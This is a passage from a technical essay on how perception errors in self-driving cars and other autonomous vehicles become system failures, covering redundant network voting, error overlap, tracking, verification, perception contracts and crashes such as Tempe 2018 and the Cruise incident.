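Antonante and colleagues also tested a scene they had not used for training, in which a deer crosses the road. The camera module missed the deer and the radar detected it, so their outputs differed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres a second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. Ten short runs cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for ordinary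 driving, but the result is much more encouraging than those of single-camera monitors.

In the same scene, however, the deer was outside the radar's field of view for a few metres, and both the camera and the lidar module missed it. The alarm stopped because their outputs agreed.

### What would count as success

Supporters of the existing classes need a monitor that flags most dangerous misses, including those in familiar scenes, and rarely stops the car needlessly. If one needless stop in 1,000 hours were acceptable, and every false alarm caused a stop, the monitor could flag only one correct frame in 72 million. Requiring repeated alarms before a stop would relax this limit, though by less than the table suggests. With such a monitor, designers could treat a wrong list much as they treat a missing one, but the camera-only monitors tested so far fall far short of these requirements.

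The case for a separate class would be stronger if triggering conditions predicted failures. If rain, glare and a few other conditions accounted for most dangerous misses, a monitor could protect the car by recognising those conditions, without judging individual lists. The results of Salvi and colleagues suggest otherwise, since weather, light and image quality gave their monitors almost no help in identifying wrong frames. However, those are crude descriptions of a scene. They omit how small a pedestrian is in the image and how much of her is hidden, and a study cited by Zimmermann and colleagues found size and occlusion to be the main factors in detection errors.

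If engineers assume that the network may do anything, the monitor succeeds when its separate sensor rarely misses an obstacle and the car rarely stops for something harmless. Ferreira and colleagues consider a car that stops for every object it senses too conservative to be useful. In the deer scene, the radar would have given such a monitor enough time to stop the car before the deer left its field of view.

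## Do redundant networks fail on the same inputs?

A designer who cannot tell when a network's list of pedestrians is wrong can still run several different networks and compare their lists. This is N-version programming applied to learned components. Three versions with a voter should tolerate one wrong version, but voting helps only if the versions are wrong on different frames. Researchers tested that condition on hand-written programs long before anyone put neural networks into cars.

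### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

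Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake, such as mishandling the angle formed by three points on a straight line. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

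Avižienis, who had helped introduce N-version programming in the 1970s, and other critics disputed the result, arguing that the task was small and that the students' development process was not strict enough to produce real diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that voting was useless. In their tests, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average group of three deciding by majority failed on about 37. Voting made failures 19 times rarer, but it would have made them several hundred times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

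The same counts give the error overlap, α, the share of one version's wrong answers on which another version is also wrong. On average, two versions both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, so α was about 2%.

### Why separate teams share mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had explained the effect a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They assume that the teams work in complete isolation but that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input *x*, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

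P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², would be the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it raises the probability of a joint failure above that first term.

Even a small variance in difficulty can make joint misses much more common than independence predicts. Suppose that 99% of the braking car's frames are easy, and a newly trained network misses someone in 0.1% of them. In the other 1%, the person is in the dark or mostly hidden, and the network has a 50% chance of missing them. One network then misses someone in about 0.6% of all frames, and two networks both do so in 0.25%. If their misses were independent, both would miss someone in 0.0036% of frames, about 70 times less often. The two networks share 42% of each one's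 misses, even though neither development team influenced the other.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. Their extension replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Joint failures would then be rarer than if the versions failed independently. In the dark, a camera and a lidar might come closer to failing on different inputs than two camera networks would.

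### How much networks overlap

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, measured how much the errors of five image classifiers overlapped. Three were neural networks: a convolutional network (the usual type for images), a deeper convolutional network, and a simpler network without convolutional layers. The other two were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by boundaries. All five learned from the same training images.

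The convolutional network was wrong on 109 of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The simpler network was also wrong on 51% of those 109, and the deeper network on 42%. On 2,520 Belgian traffic signs, the convolutional network was wrong 130 times. The simpler network was also wrong on 82% of those 130, and the deeper network on 58%. (One entry in the published table implies 74% for the deeper network, but it contradicts the other entries, which agree on 58%.) These overlaps are far larger than the 2% among Knight and Leveson's programs, though the tasks and error rates are too different for a close comparison.

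Published overlap figures also depend on how overlap is defined. The random forest misclassified 293 digits, and the convolutional network misclassified 82 of the same digits. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) divides the shared errors by the smaller set of errors, here the network's, which would give 75%, while a 2025 study discussed below divides by the larger set, here the forest's, which would give 28%.

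Shared training images probably explain part of the overlap, because they leave every version with the same gaps. If the images don't include a person pushing a bicycle at night, changing the architecture may not help. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared classifiers trained in many ways and found that their errors became less alike as their training methods and data diverged.

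Versions trained on different data can still fail on the same inputs. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that some adversarial images made for one network also misled networks with a different design, and even a network trained on a separate half of the data. An attacker may therefore be able to fool several versions without access to all of them. Attacks do not always transfer, though. When Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested slowdown attacks on YOLO detectors, the attacks did not carry over from one version to another.

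A simpler way to obtain different answers is to give one network several variants of the same image. Machida shifted each digit two pixels to the left, rotated it by 20 degrees or added noise. The network misread 109 of the original digits, but only 43 were misread in the original and all three variants. On 45 images of stop signs, however, the network misread three originals and also misread every variant of those three. It read all four versions correctly for only 13 of the 45 signs, mostly because it often misread the rotated version.

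Two cameras at different angles would provide more natural variants of the same input. In Machida's model, β is the probability that a network is wrong on the second image given that it was wrong on the first. Suppose each network is wrong 20% of the time, each is also wrong on half of the images the other gets wrong (α = 0.5), and β is 0.4. Two networks that share a camera are then both wrong 10% of the time, and one network with two cameras is wrong on both images 8% of the time. Two networks with separate cameras are both wrong 5.5% of the time, which is still above the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The error rate, α and β in this example are illustrative, and Machida did not measure β for real cameras.

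### What overlap does to a majority vote

Let *p* be the probability that a version is wrong. If three versions fail independently, exactly two are wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With overlap α, two given versions are both wrong with probability α*p*. A model by Ege, Eyler and Karakas (2001) assumes that the third version shares the same fraction α of those joint errors. All three are then wrong with probability α²*p*, and the two are wrong while the third is right with probability α*p* − α²*p*, or α*p*(1 − α). There are three such pairs, so the vote fails with probability

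3α*p*(1 − α) + α²*p* = α(3 − 2α)*p*

Voting beats a single version if this is less than *p*, which means α(3 − 2α) < 1. Rearranged, the condition is

(2α − 1)(α − 1) > 0

Unless the versions share all their errors, α is below 1 and the second factor is negative. The first factor must then also be negative, so α must be below 0.5. When α is 0.75, the vote fails 12.5% more often than a single version because it overrules a correct version more often than it corrects a wrong one.

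The table uses Machida's published figures to compare the number of images that at least two of three versions got wrong with the number the best version got wrong and the number expected if the versions' errors were independent.

| Versions and test images | Best version alone | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine; 10,000 digits | 109 | 193 | 15 |
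| Three networks; 10,000 digits | 89 | 90 | 4 |
| Convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine; 2,520 signs | 130 | 230 | 73 |
| Three networks; 2,520 signs | 130 | 149 | 35 |

The vote did not beat the best version in any row. In the first row, the vote corrected 20 of the convolutional network's errors but overruled the network on 104 digits that it had read correctly.

The threshold of 0.5 is only a rough guide. For the three digit-recognition networks, the average overlap is 0.42 and the formula predicts 107 failures of the vote, more than the actual 90. The three networks tended to fail together on hard images, so the failures were concentrated on fewer images than the formula assumes. The formula also compares the vote with an average version, but a designer who knows which version is best could use that one alone.

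*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça et al., 2025) applies the model to three networks that recognise German traffic signs. The networks misclassified an average of 6.3% of 12,630 test images, and the paper gives their overlap as 0.444. With these values, the formula that assumes independent failures predicts that voting would reduce the error rate to 1.1%, while the formula that includes overlap predicts a reduction only to 5.9%.

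Their table nevertheless gives a failure probability of about 0.011 for three undamaged versions. The agreement with the independent formula is a coincidence. The table contains values calculated from a formula, not counts of actual votes, and that formula has a misplaced bracket:

[3α*p*(1 − α) + α²]*p*

The first term contains *p* twice, which makes it about 16 times too small. The table's figures also give an overlap of 0.370, not the stated 0.444. With 0.370, the incorrect formula reproduces the published 0.0114, while the correct one gives 0.053. The corrected model predicts a wrong vote on 5% to 6% of signs, depending on which overlap is right.

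Three replicas can still tolerate one wrong answer, but at an overlap of 0.444, when one version is wrong, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the other two is also wrong.

### When disagreement withholds the output

In Wen and colleagues' model of a system whose versions suffer damage and are periodically restarted, two versions are more reliable than three (0.967 versus 0.953). Correcting the bracket would widen the gap.

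Two versions do better because the voter withholds its output when they disagree, and the model does not count a withheld output as an error. A wrong output requires both versions to be wrong, which has a probability of

α*p* = 0.444 × 0.063 = 2.8%

The versions disagree when exactly one is wrong, with a probability of

2*p*(1 − α) = 2 × 0.063 × 0.556 = 7.0%

The system is correct on the remaining 90.2% of inputs, compared with 93.7% for one version. The voter turns some value failures into omissions but also discards some correct answers. The 2.8% is an upper limit, because two versions can also be wrong in different ways, and the voter detects that disagreement.

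If the braking car's detectors had these rates, the controller would miss 1.4 of its 20 lists each second. It could bridge isolated gaps, but two networks that disagree about a half-hidden person in one frame will probably disagree in the next, and the controller has to treat a long gap as a crash.

For pedestrian detection, a designer could instead have the car brake when either network reports someone. The car would then miss only the people whom both networks miss, without discarding a whole list. It would also brake for false detections by either network.

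*Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) compares voting with recovery blocks. It combines a vision transformer, a large and accurate type of network, with faster convolutional networks. In the recovery block, two convolutional networks run first. If they agree, the system accepts their answer. If not, it runs the transformer, which either decides alone or casts the third vote.

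The published reliability covers only the images for which the system gave an answer. The table below converts the results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, into shares of all 10,000 test images.

| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer alone | 91.8% | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3 ms |
| Vote of three | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 19.2 ms |
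| Recovery block, transformer decides | 91.7% | 8.4% | 0% | 11.3 ms |
| Recovery block, transformer casts third vote | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 11.3 ms |
| Vote of four | 85.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 23.5 ms |

Voting reduced the number of both wrong and right answers. On the images where the three-version vote withheld an answer, the transformer alone would have been right about half the time.

The recovery block with a third vote gives the same answers as the ordinary vote, because once the first two networks agree, the third, a transformer, cannot change the result. The recovery block takes less time on average because the transformer usually does not run, but a designer with a fixed deadline must still allow for frames on which all three networks run. When the transformer alone determines the result, the recovery block is slower than just using the transformer and no more accurate. The acceptance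 test is agreement between the first two networks, so an error they share passes the test and the transformer does not run.

### Restarting versions that have been damaged

Voting works better against faults that affect one version at a time, such as a damaged weight. But a second version may be damaged before anyone repairs the first. Wen and colleagues therefore restart the versions in turn, reloading each from a safe copy even if nothing seems to be wrong with it.

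They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector. The car drove eight routes of about 30 seconds each, five times with a restart every three seconds and five times without restarts. It collided with another vehicle in 33 of the 40 drives without restarts and had no collisions in the 40 drives with them. On one route the researchers also varied the interval between restarts, and the number of drives with a collision rose steadily from none of five at three seconds to three of five at nine seconds.

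The faults were highly artificial. The researchers replaced randomly chosen weights with values between −100 and 300, although most weights in such networks are well below 1. They also set the average time before a version was damaged to eight seconds, so that faults would occur within a short drive. No ordinary source of memory errors would damage a car's detectors this often. The experiment shows that frequent reloading can keep up with a rapid series of weight faults, but it does not estimate how many collisions restarts would prevent on the road.

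Restarts also don't fix errors that the versions learned in training, since the safe copy contains them too. When the simulated detectors disagreed, the car kept its current speed and steering. That is harmless on an empty road, but if the detectors disagree about a person ahead, the car continues towards that person.

### Voting on parts of an image

Traffic-sign networks give one answer per image, so a vote accepts or rejects the whole answer. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes voting on each pixel instead. Three networks with different architectures, trained on the same data, mark the pixels that belong to the train's own track. A pixel counts as track if at least two networks mark it.

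The researchers scored each result by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and real tracks divided by the total area they cover. On 2,328 test images, the vote scored higher than the best of the three networks on 32% of images and higher than the middle one on almost 85%. It scored lower than the worst network on 13 images, by at most 0.01. In one example, each network had marked a different false area beside the track, so none of them won a majority.

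These results are better than those for whole images because a network can be wrong in one part of an image and right in another. But small gains in area may not improve safety, and the researchers point out that most of the test images were simple. They did not report how often two networks made the same dangerous error.

Selecting the network with the highest confidence gave the best result on 57% of images and the worst on just over 10%. In a dark tunnel, one network found no track and gave its answer a confidence of 1.0, although the other two had found parts of the track.

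Comparing the networks produced a better warning. The system multiplies the confidence of the combined result by the average intersection over union between pairs of networks. If two networks have an intersection over union of 0.95 and the third detects nothing, the average is (0.95 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.32, so even a confidence of 1 becomes 0.32. That is below the study's threshold of 0.56, so the train would slow down. A higher threshold makes the accepted results slightly more accurate but rejects more of them, and above about 0.8 the system soon rejects nearly all results. If all three networks marked the same wrong track, the average would still be high.

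### Why driving channels cannot simply vote

Some cars contain several complete driving channels, each with its own perception and planning software. Channels that were built differently can give different outputs without any of them being wrong. Engineers call this replica indeterminism, and Fu and colleagues say it makes ordinary majority voting unsuitable for such systems.

A small difference in measurement can make redundant channels disagree. Suppose two channels brake when an obstacle is less than 22.5 metres away. If one measures 22.4 metres and the other 22.6, the first brakes and the second waits for the next frame. Both measurements are within normal accuracy, but the voter receives opposite commands.

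Plans can differ even more. If a box is lying in the road, one channel may steer 1.5 metres to the left, another 1.5 metres to the right, and a third may stop. All three plans could be safe, and none has a majority. Averaging the two steering plans would send the car into the box. A voter could allow small differences, but no reasonable tolerance would make left and right count as the same answer.

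Different channels are still useful if one works when another fails. Fu and colleagues looked for such cases by running three driving systems in a simulator: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot. Their computer could not run all three at once, so they repeated each scene with identical traffic. A script drove the car while the systems only observed the road. Ten scenes had random crossing traffic and one had a car ahead turning left, all in clear weather.

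| Output insufficiency | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Object that isn't there | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, direction or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 24 |

The totals are not a fair ranking of the systems, because the systems were designed for different tasks. Autoware.Auto was a parking demonstration, openpilot was meant for motorways, and only Apollo displayed predictions of other road users' paths.

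In one scene, a cyclist rode quickly across the car's path. Apollo, the most capable system overall, detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, whereas Autoware.Auto detected it as it reached the junction. In another, Apollo overestimated the size of the car in front, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly. These scenes show that a weaker channel can sometimes compensate for a stronger one's errors. Fu and colleagues did not count how often the channels failed together, so their experiment gives no value for α.

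The proposed Daruma design selects one channel instead of combining all the channels' outputs. It checks each channel's planned path against the other channels' models of the surroundings, and combines the results with those of ordinary fault monitors to give each channel a safety score. An arbiter uses these scores to decide which channel controls the vehicle.

In the cyclist scene, Apollo might plan to drive straight on. That plan is safe in Apollo's model, which contains no cyclist, but leads to a collision in Autoware.Auto's model. If Autoware.Auto planned to brake, its plan would be safe in both models, so the arbiter should choose Autoware.Auto. The channels do not have to agree on a plan, and the arbiter does not need information about why Apollo missed the cyclist.

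Conversely, if Autoware.Auto reports a cyclist who does not exist, Apollo's correct plan gets a low score and the car may brake unnecessarily. Fu and colleagues left the scoring algorithms and tests of the complete design to future work, so their study does not show how often this would happen.

Daruma also depends on at least one channel detecting the danger. If every channel misses the person pushing a bicycle, driving straight on appears safe in every model and gets a good score. Channels that use different sensors may miss the same object less often. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, builds one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each forms its own model of the surroundings.

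## When does a wrong output become a system failure?

If every channel misses a pedestrian for only one frame, the car brakes 50 milliseconds late, but if they all miss her for three seconds, the car hits her. Both are unsignalled value failures in the old terminology because its classes describe one output at a time, while the brake controller acts on a stream of 20 lists a second.

When a component stops producing output, the old scheme calls a short failure an omission and a lasting one a crash. It has no matching terms for brief and lasting runs of wrong values. Avižienis and colleagues divide faults into permanent and transient ones, but a fault's duration doesn't determine how long the output stays wrong. A permanent fault, such as a gap in the training data, can cause wrong outputs in one frame or a hundred.

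### The same miss rate with different consequences

Suppose a pedestrian is always in view and the detector misses her in 1% of frames. Ten independent misses in a row have a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. But misses in successive frames are seldom independent, and if each one leads to another with probability 0.9, the probability of ten in a row is

0.01 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0039

or about 0.4%. Ten frames last half a second, in which a car at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres.

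All four detectors in this table miss 1% of frames, so a test that only counts frames would give them the same score:

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Runs of 10 frames or more (at least 7.5 m) | Runs of 40 frames or more (at least 30 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1 frame | One in 160 billion years | Practically never |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.7 an hour | One in 170,000 years |
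| 90% | 10 frames | 28 an hour | 1.2 an hour |
| 99% | 100 frames | 6.6 an hour | 4.9 an hour |

The last column matters most. Under the earlier braking rule, the car needs 21.75 metres to stop, so a run of 40 misses can last from the moment the car should brake for a person until it reaches her.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of such runs on Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. The researchers replaced Apollo's perception with artificial lists in which objects switched at random between detected and missed, and had the car follow another vehicle to a red light. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low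 detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

### What tracking absorbs

Short gaps in detection are harmless largely because of the tracker, a program between the detector and the planning software. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each person. At every frame, it uses these to predict each person's new position, matches the new detections to the predictions and corrects the positions. If no detection matches a person, the tracker keeps using the predicted position for a limited time, which engineers call coasting.

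The correction usually has the form

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

A Kalman filter, the most common method, calculates *K* from the uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose *K* is 0.2 and the detector places a standing person 3 metres too far away. If the error lasts one frame, the estimate is off by 60 centimetres and recovers over the next few frames. If it lasts ten frames, the estimate is off by 3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 2.7 metres, because the filter is designed to follow real changes and a lasting error looks like one. With a smaller *K*, the error would build up more slowly, but the car would also react later when the person really moved.

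Tests with random misses make tracking look very effective because most of the gaps are short. *Smart Surveillance* (2024) deleted 30% of detections at random, and a common tracking score fell from 69.2 to 48.3. Coasting for three frames brought it back to 65.7. If misses are independent at that rate, fewer than 3% of gaps last longer than three frames. Longer coasting makes the tracker keep people who have left. On the original detections, extending coasting from zero to ten frames raised false positives from 53 to 302.

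Real gaps in detection are harder to bridge. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) gave seven trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot and checked whether each tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place when the detector lost someone. After one second, the best tracker, SimpleTrack, succeeded in 45.4% of cases, the researchers' own tracker in 37.0%, and the other five in fewer than 1%. A version given the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8%, so much of the difficulty lies in predicting where people walk.

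SimpleTrack also ran at a median of only 2.2 frames a second on a Jetson Orin, while a typical lidar delivers ten. A designer who chose it for its persistence would trade a value failure for a performance failure. The results depend on the trackers' settings, which Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tuned for a general accuracy score, and some trackers might coast for longer if tuned for that purpose.

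A warning system can also wait for several detections in a row before warning, as a monitor can wait for repeated alarms. In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025), waiting helped considerably on camera recordings with annotated objects. It helped much less without the annotations, where noisy distance estimates led the tracker to split objects or mix them up.

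### Judging errors by what the car does

Some errors have no effect however long they last. *MTBF Model for AVs* counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. For a distance error that makes a scene look safer than it is, the condition is

perceived distance > required distance > real distance

If the required distance is 21.75 metres, reporting a person at 24 metres who is really at 20 is a relevant error. Reporting a person at 60 metres who is really at 45 is a larger error, but the car can continue safely at either distance.

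Duration matters for false alarms too. In the paper's data from German motorways, a false alarm had to cause hard braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. A one-second alarm at 130 kilometres an hour could cause a serious collision only if the next car was less than 20 metres behind.

Such measures are more informative to a designer than average accuracy, but they apply to only one planner. *PEM* (2023) points out that no measure carries over easily to every driving policy, because different driving styles require different things from perception. In an extreme case, Piazzoni and colleagues found that their car behaved unsafely around a pedestrian standing in the road even when it received perfect positions, so adding position errors made no difference. Those errors would have counted as irrelevant under a task-aware measure, but they could matter once the planner was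 repaired.

### How a small bias builds up

A controller's commands affect what its sensors measure next, so an error too small to matter in any single frame can still take the vehicle far off course.

Suppose an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres a second, and a network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. If the heading estimate were always wrong by one degree and the aircraft steered by heading alone, it would drift sideways by 8.7 centimetres a second and be 10 metres from the centreline in just under two minutes.

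A controller that also uses the distance from the centreline stops the drift. Let *p* be that distance, θ the heading error, and *p̂* and *θ̂* the network's estimates of them. The controller turns the aircraft at the rate

*u* = tan(*a* *p̂* + *b* *θ̂*)

With a constant heading bias *e* and a correct distance estimate, the aircraft settles on a straight path where the two terms cancel:

*a* *p* + *b* *e* = 0, so *p* = −(*b*/*a*) *e*

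With gains *a* = −0.013 and *b* = −0.44, each degree of bias shifts the path by about 59 centimetres. Feedback limits this shift but does not remove it, and the ratio of the two gains determines how much remains. A larger magnitude of *b* makes the controller rely more on the biased estimate and moves the aircraft farther from the centreline.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

Those gains come from *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025), which examines what the worst possible sequence of errors could do. It uses closed-loop verification, in which engineers analyse the network, the controller and the machine together.

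Lin and colleagues measured the network's distance and heading errors on test images from a flight simulator, then set bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. Within those bounds, the error could take any value at any moment. Their simulated aircraft started on the centreline, correctly aligned, and failed if it got 10 metres away within 20 seconds.

The method works backwards from the failure, in which the aircraft leaves the runway. It divides the possible positions and headings into a grid and calculates, for each point, the aircraft's smallest margin to the runway edge if every error were as harmful as possible. A positive margin means that no sequence of errors within the bounds can push the aircraft off the runway in the time considered. Because the steering rule is simple, the computer can find the most harmful error exactly, and each analysis took at most two seconds.

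The starting position was provably safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. The proof failed at 99.7%, but other values of *a* and *b* kept the aircraft safe. Too high a distance gain caused overcorrection, and too high a heading gain let the aircraft drift off course while its estimates still showed it aligned.

The 99.68% is a share of images, not of runs. If the network processed ten images a second, a 20-second run would contain 200. If errors were independent, all 200 images would stay within the bounds in only 53% of runs. The proof would not cover the other runs, though they would not necessarily end off the runway, since one bad image rarely matters. If errors outside the bounds were clustered, more runs would contain none, but the remaining runs could contain many in a row, which is the dangerous case.

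In a second study, of a lunar rover in the dark, Lin and colleagues compared this analysis with 10,000 random simulations from each starting state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states because random errors tend to cancel from one moment to the next, while worst-case errors push consistently in one direction.

A bound can hold for a whole journey, but it has to be looser than one that holds for a single step. The simplest method divides the permitted risk evenly among the steps, so 95% confidence over 200 steps requires 99.975% at each one. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note that such bounds become too loose to be useful as the number of steps grows. They instead calculate separate bounds for different states, because a network's errors often depend on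 where the vehicle is and how fast it moves. On a simulated car with a camera and a small racing car with lidar, this method gave much tighter predictions of where the vehicle could go than bounds that varied only with time.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how wrong a network may be in each situation if the whole system is to stay safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule *M* that gives, for every true state *x*, the set *M*(*x*) of permitted outputs. *R* is a set of safe states. The contract must meet two conditions for every *x* in *R*:

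- Conformance: in every environment considered, the network's output lies in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: whichever output in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, the next state is still in *R*.

If both conditions hold and the system starts in *R*, it never leaves. This resembles a failure assumption, except that it limits the size of the error in each situation instead of the class of failure. Conformance corresponds to coverage, and engineers usually have to estimate it from tests. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses data to find the conditions under which an aircraft can land safely by camera, and identifies low sun as a condition that may break the guarantee.

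The true state is unknown during a drive, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to infer which true states could have produced a given report. If the contract allows reported distances to be off by up to 20%, a report of 24 metres could come from a person anywhere between 20 and 30 metres away. The controller acts on the most dangerous possibility, which is 20 metres. That is less than 21.75 metres, so the car in the braking example would brake.

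In simulations of adaptive cruise control in different weather, the original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept 33 of them safe and lengthened journeys by an average of only 2.8%. The paper attributes the failures in the other 12 to a contract learned from data that did not fully match the network's behaviour.

A contract that states which errors the detector may make works better for wrong distances than for missing people. If the contract allows the detector to miss a person at 20 metres, someone may be standing there when the detector returns an empty list, and a controller that assumes the worst has to brake on every empty road. If the contract forbids such misses, a real detector will not meet it. Developers can instead write the contract for a sequence of frames, for example by allowing three misses in a row but not ten, as Burton does when he requires a detection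 within *N* images. The contract would then describe the stream the controller acts on, but developers would have to test how long misses last as well as how often they occur.

### Tempe, March 2018

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a test car operated by Uber and a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists what the software recorded:

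| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
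| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but it misclassified her and, for 4.4 seconds, predicted her path incorrectly. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms, while the car travelled about 19 metres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour (63 kilometres an hour).

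Deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction made any time up to a little over two seconds before the crash would have left enough room to stop.

Each wrong classification and each wrong path was a value failure, and the system reported no sensor or system failures. But the older category of value failure does not capture that changes in classification and path caused much of the harm. Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced this in a simulator that detected a crossing pedestrian perfectly in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new obstacle. As the chance of this approached one half, the software could not estimate her velocity and did not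 brake. When the car was following another vehicle, frequent short losses of detection had been less harmful than rare long ones. The vehicle ahead was already in the car's path, so its position was enough, whereas the danger from a crossing pedestrian depends on where she is going.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results support engineers who want a separate safety layer regardless of what the main software does. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep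 an object's history when its classification changes.

### San Francisco, October 2023

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his study of the crash on the published reports, which include a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

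According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The software then made the dangerous error of classifying the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports two more errors. The woman had dropped out of the lidar detector's view, and the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour with her underneath. Covering that distance at that speed takes 1.8 seconds, but the car started from a standstill, so the error lasted somewhat longer.

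"Value failure" describes the wrong impact type and the wrong lane well. It also makes sense to assess a single output here, because one wrong classification was enough to start the manoeuvre. A tracker can smooth a person's position over many frames, but a collision happens once, so its classification can't be smoothed in the same way. The software used a wrong value to choose pulling over, which was supposed to be the safe response. A fallback that stopped the car after any collision and kept it still until a person had checked would not have depended on the impact type.

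### Las Vegas, April 2025

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after an unoccupied one collided with a car in Las Vegas. According to the company, the car approached the road from a driveway and stopped in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and moved to the right. The car stayed where it was, and the robotaxi braked hard too late to avoid the collision.

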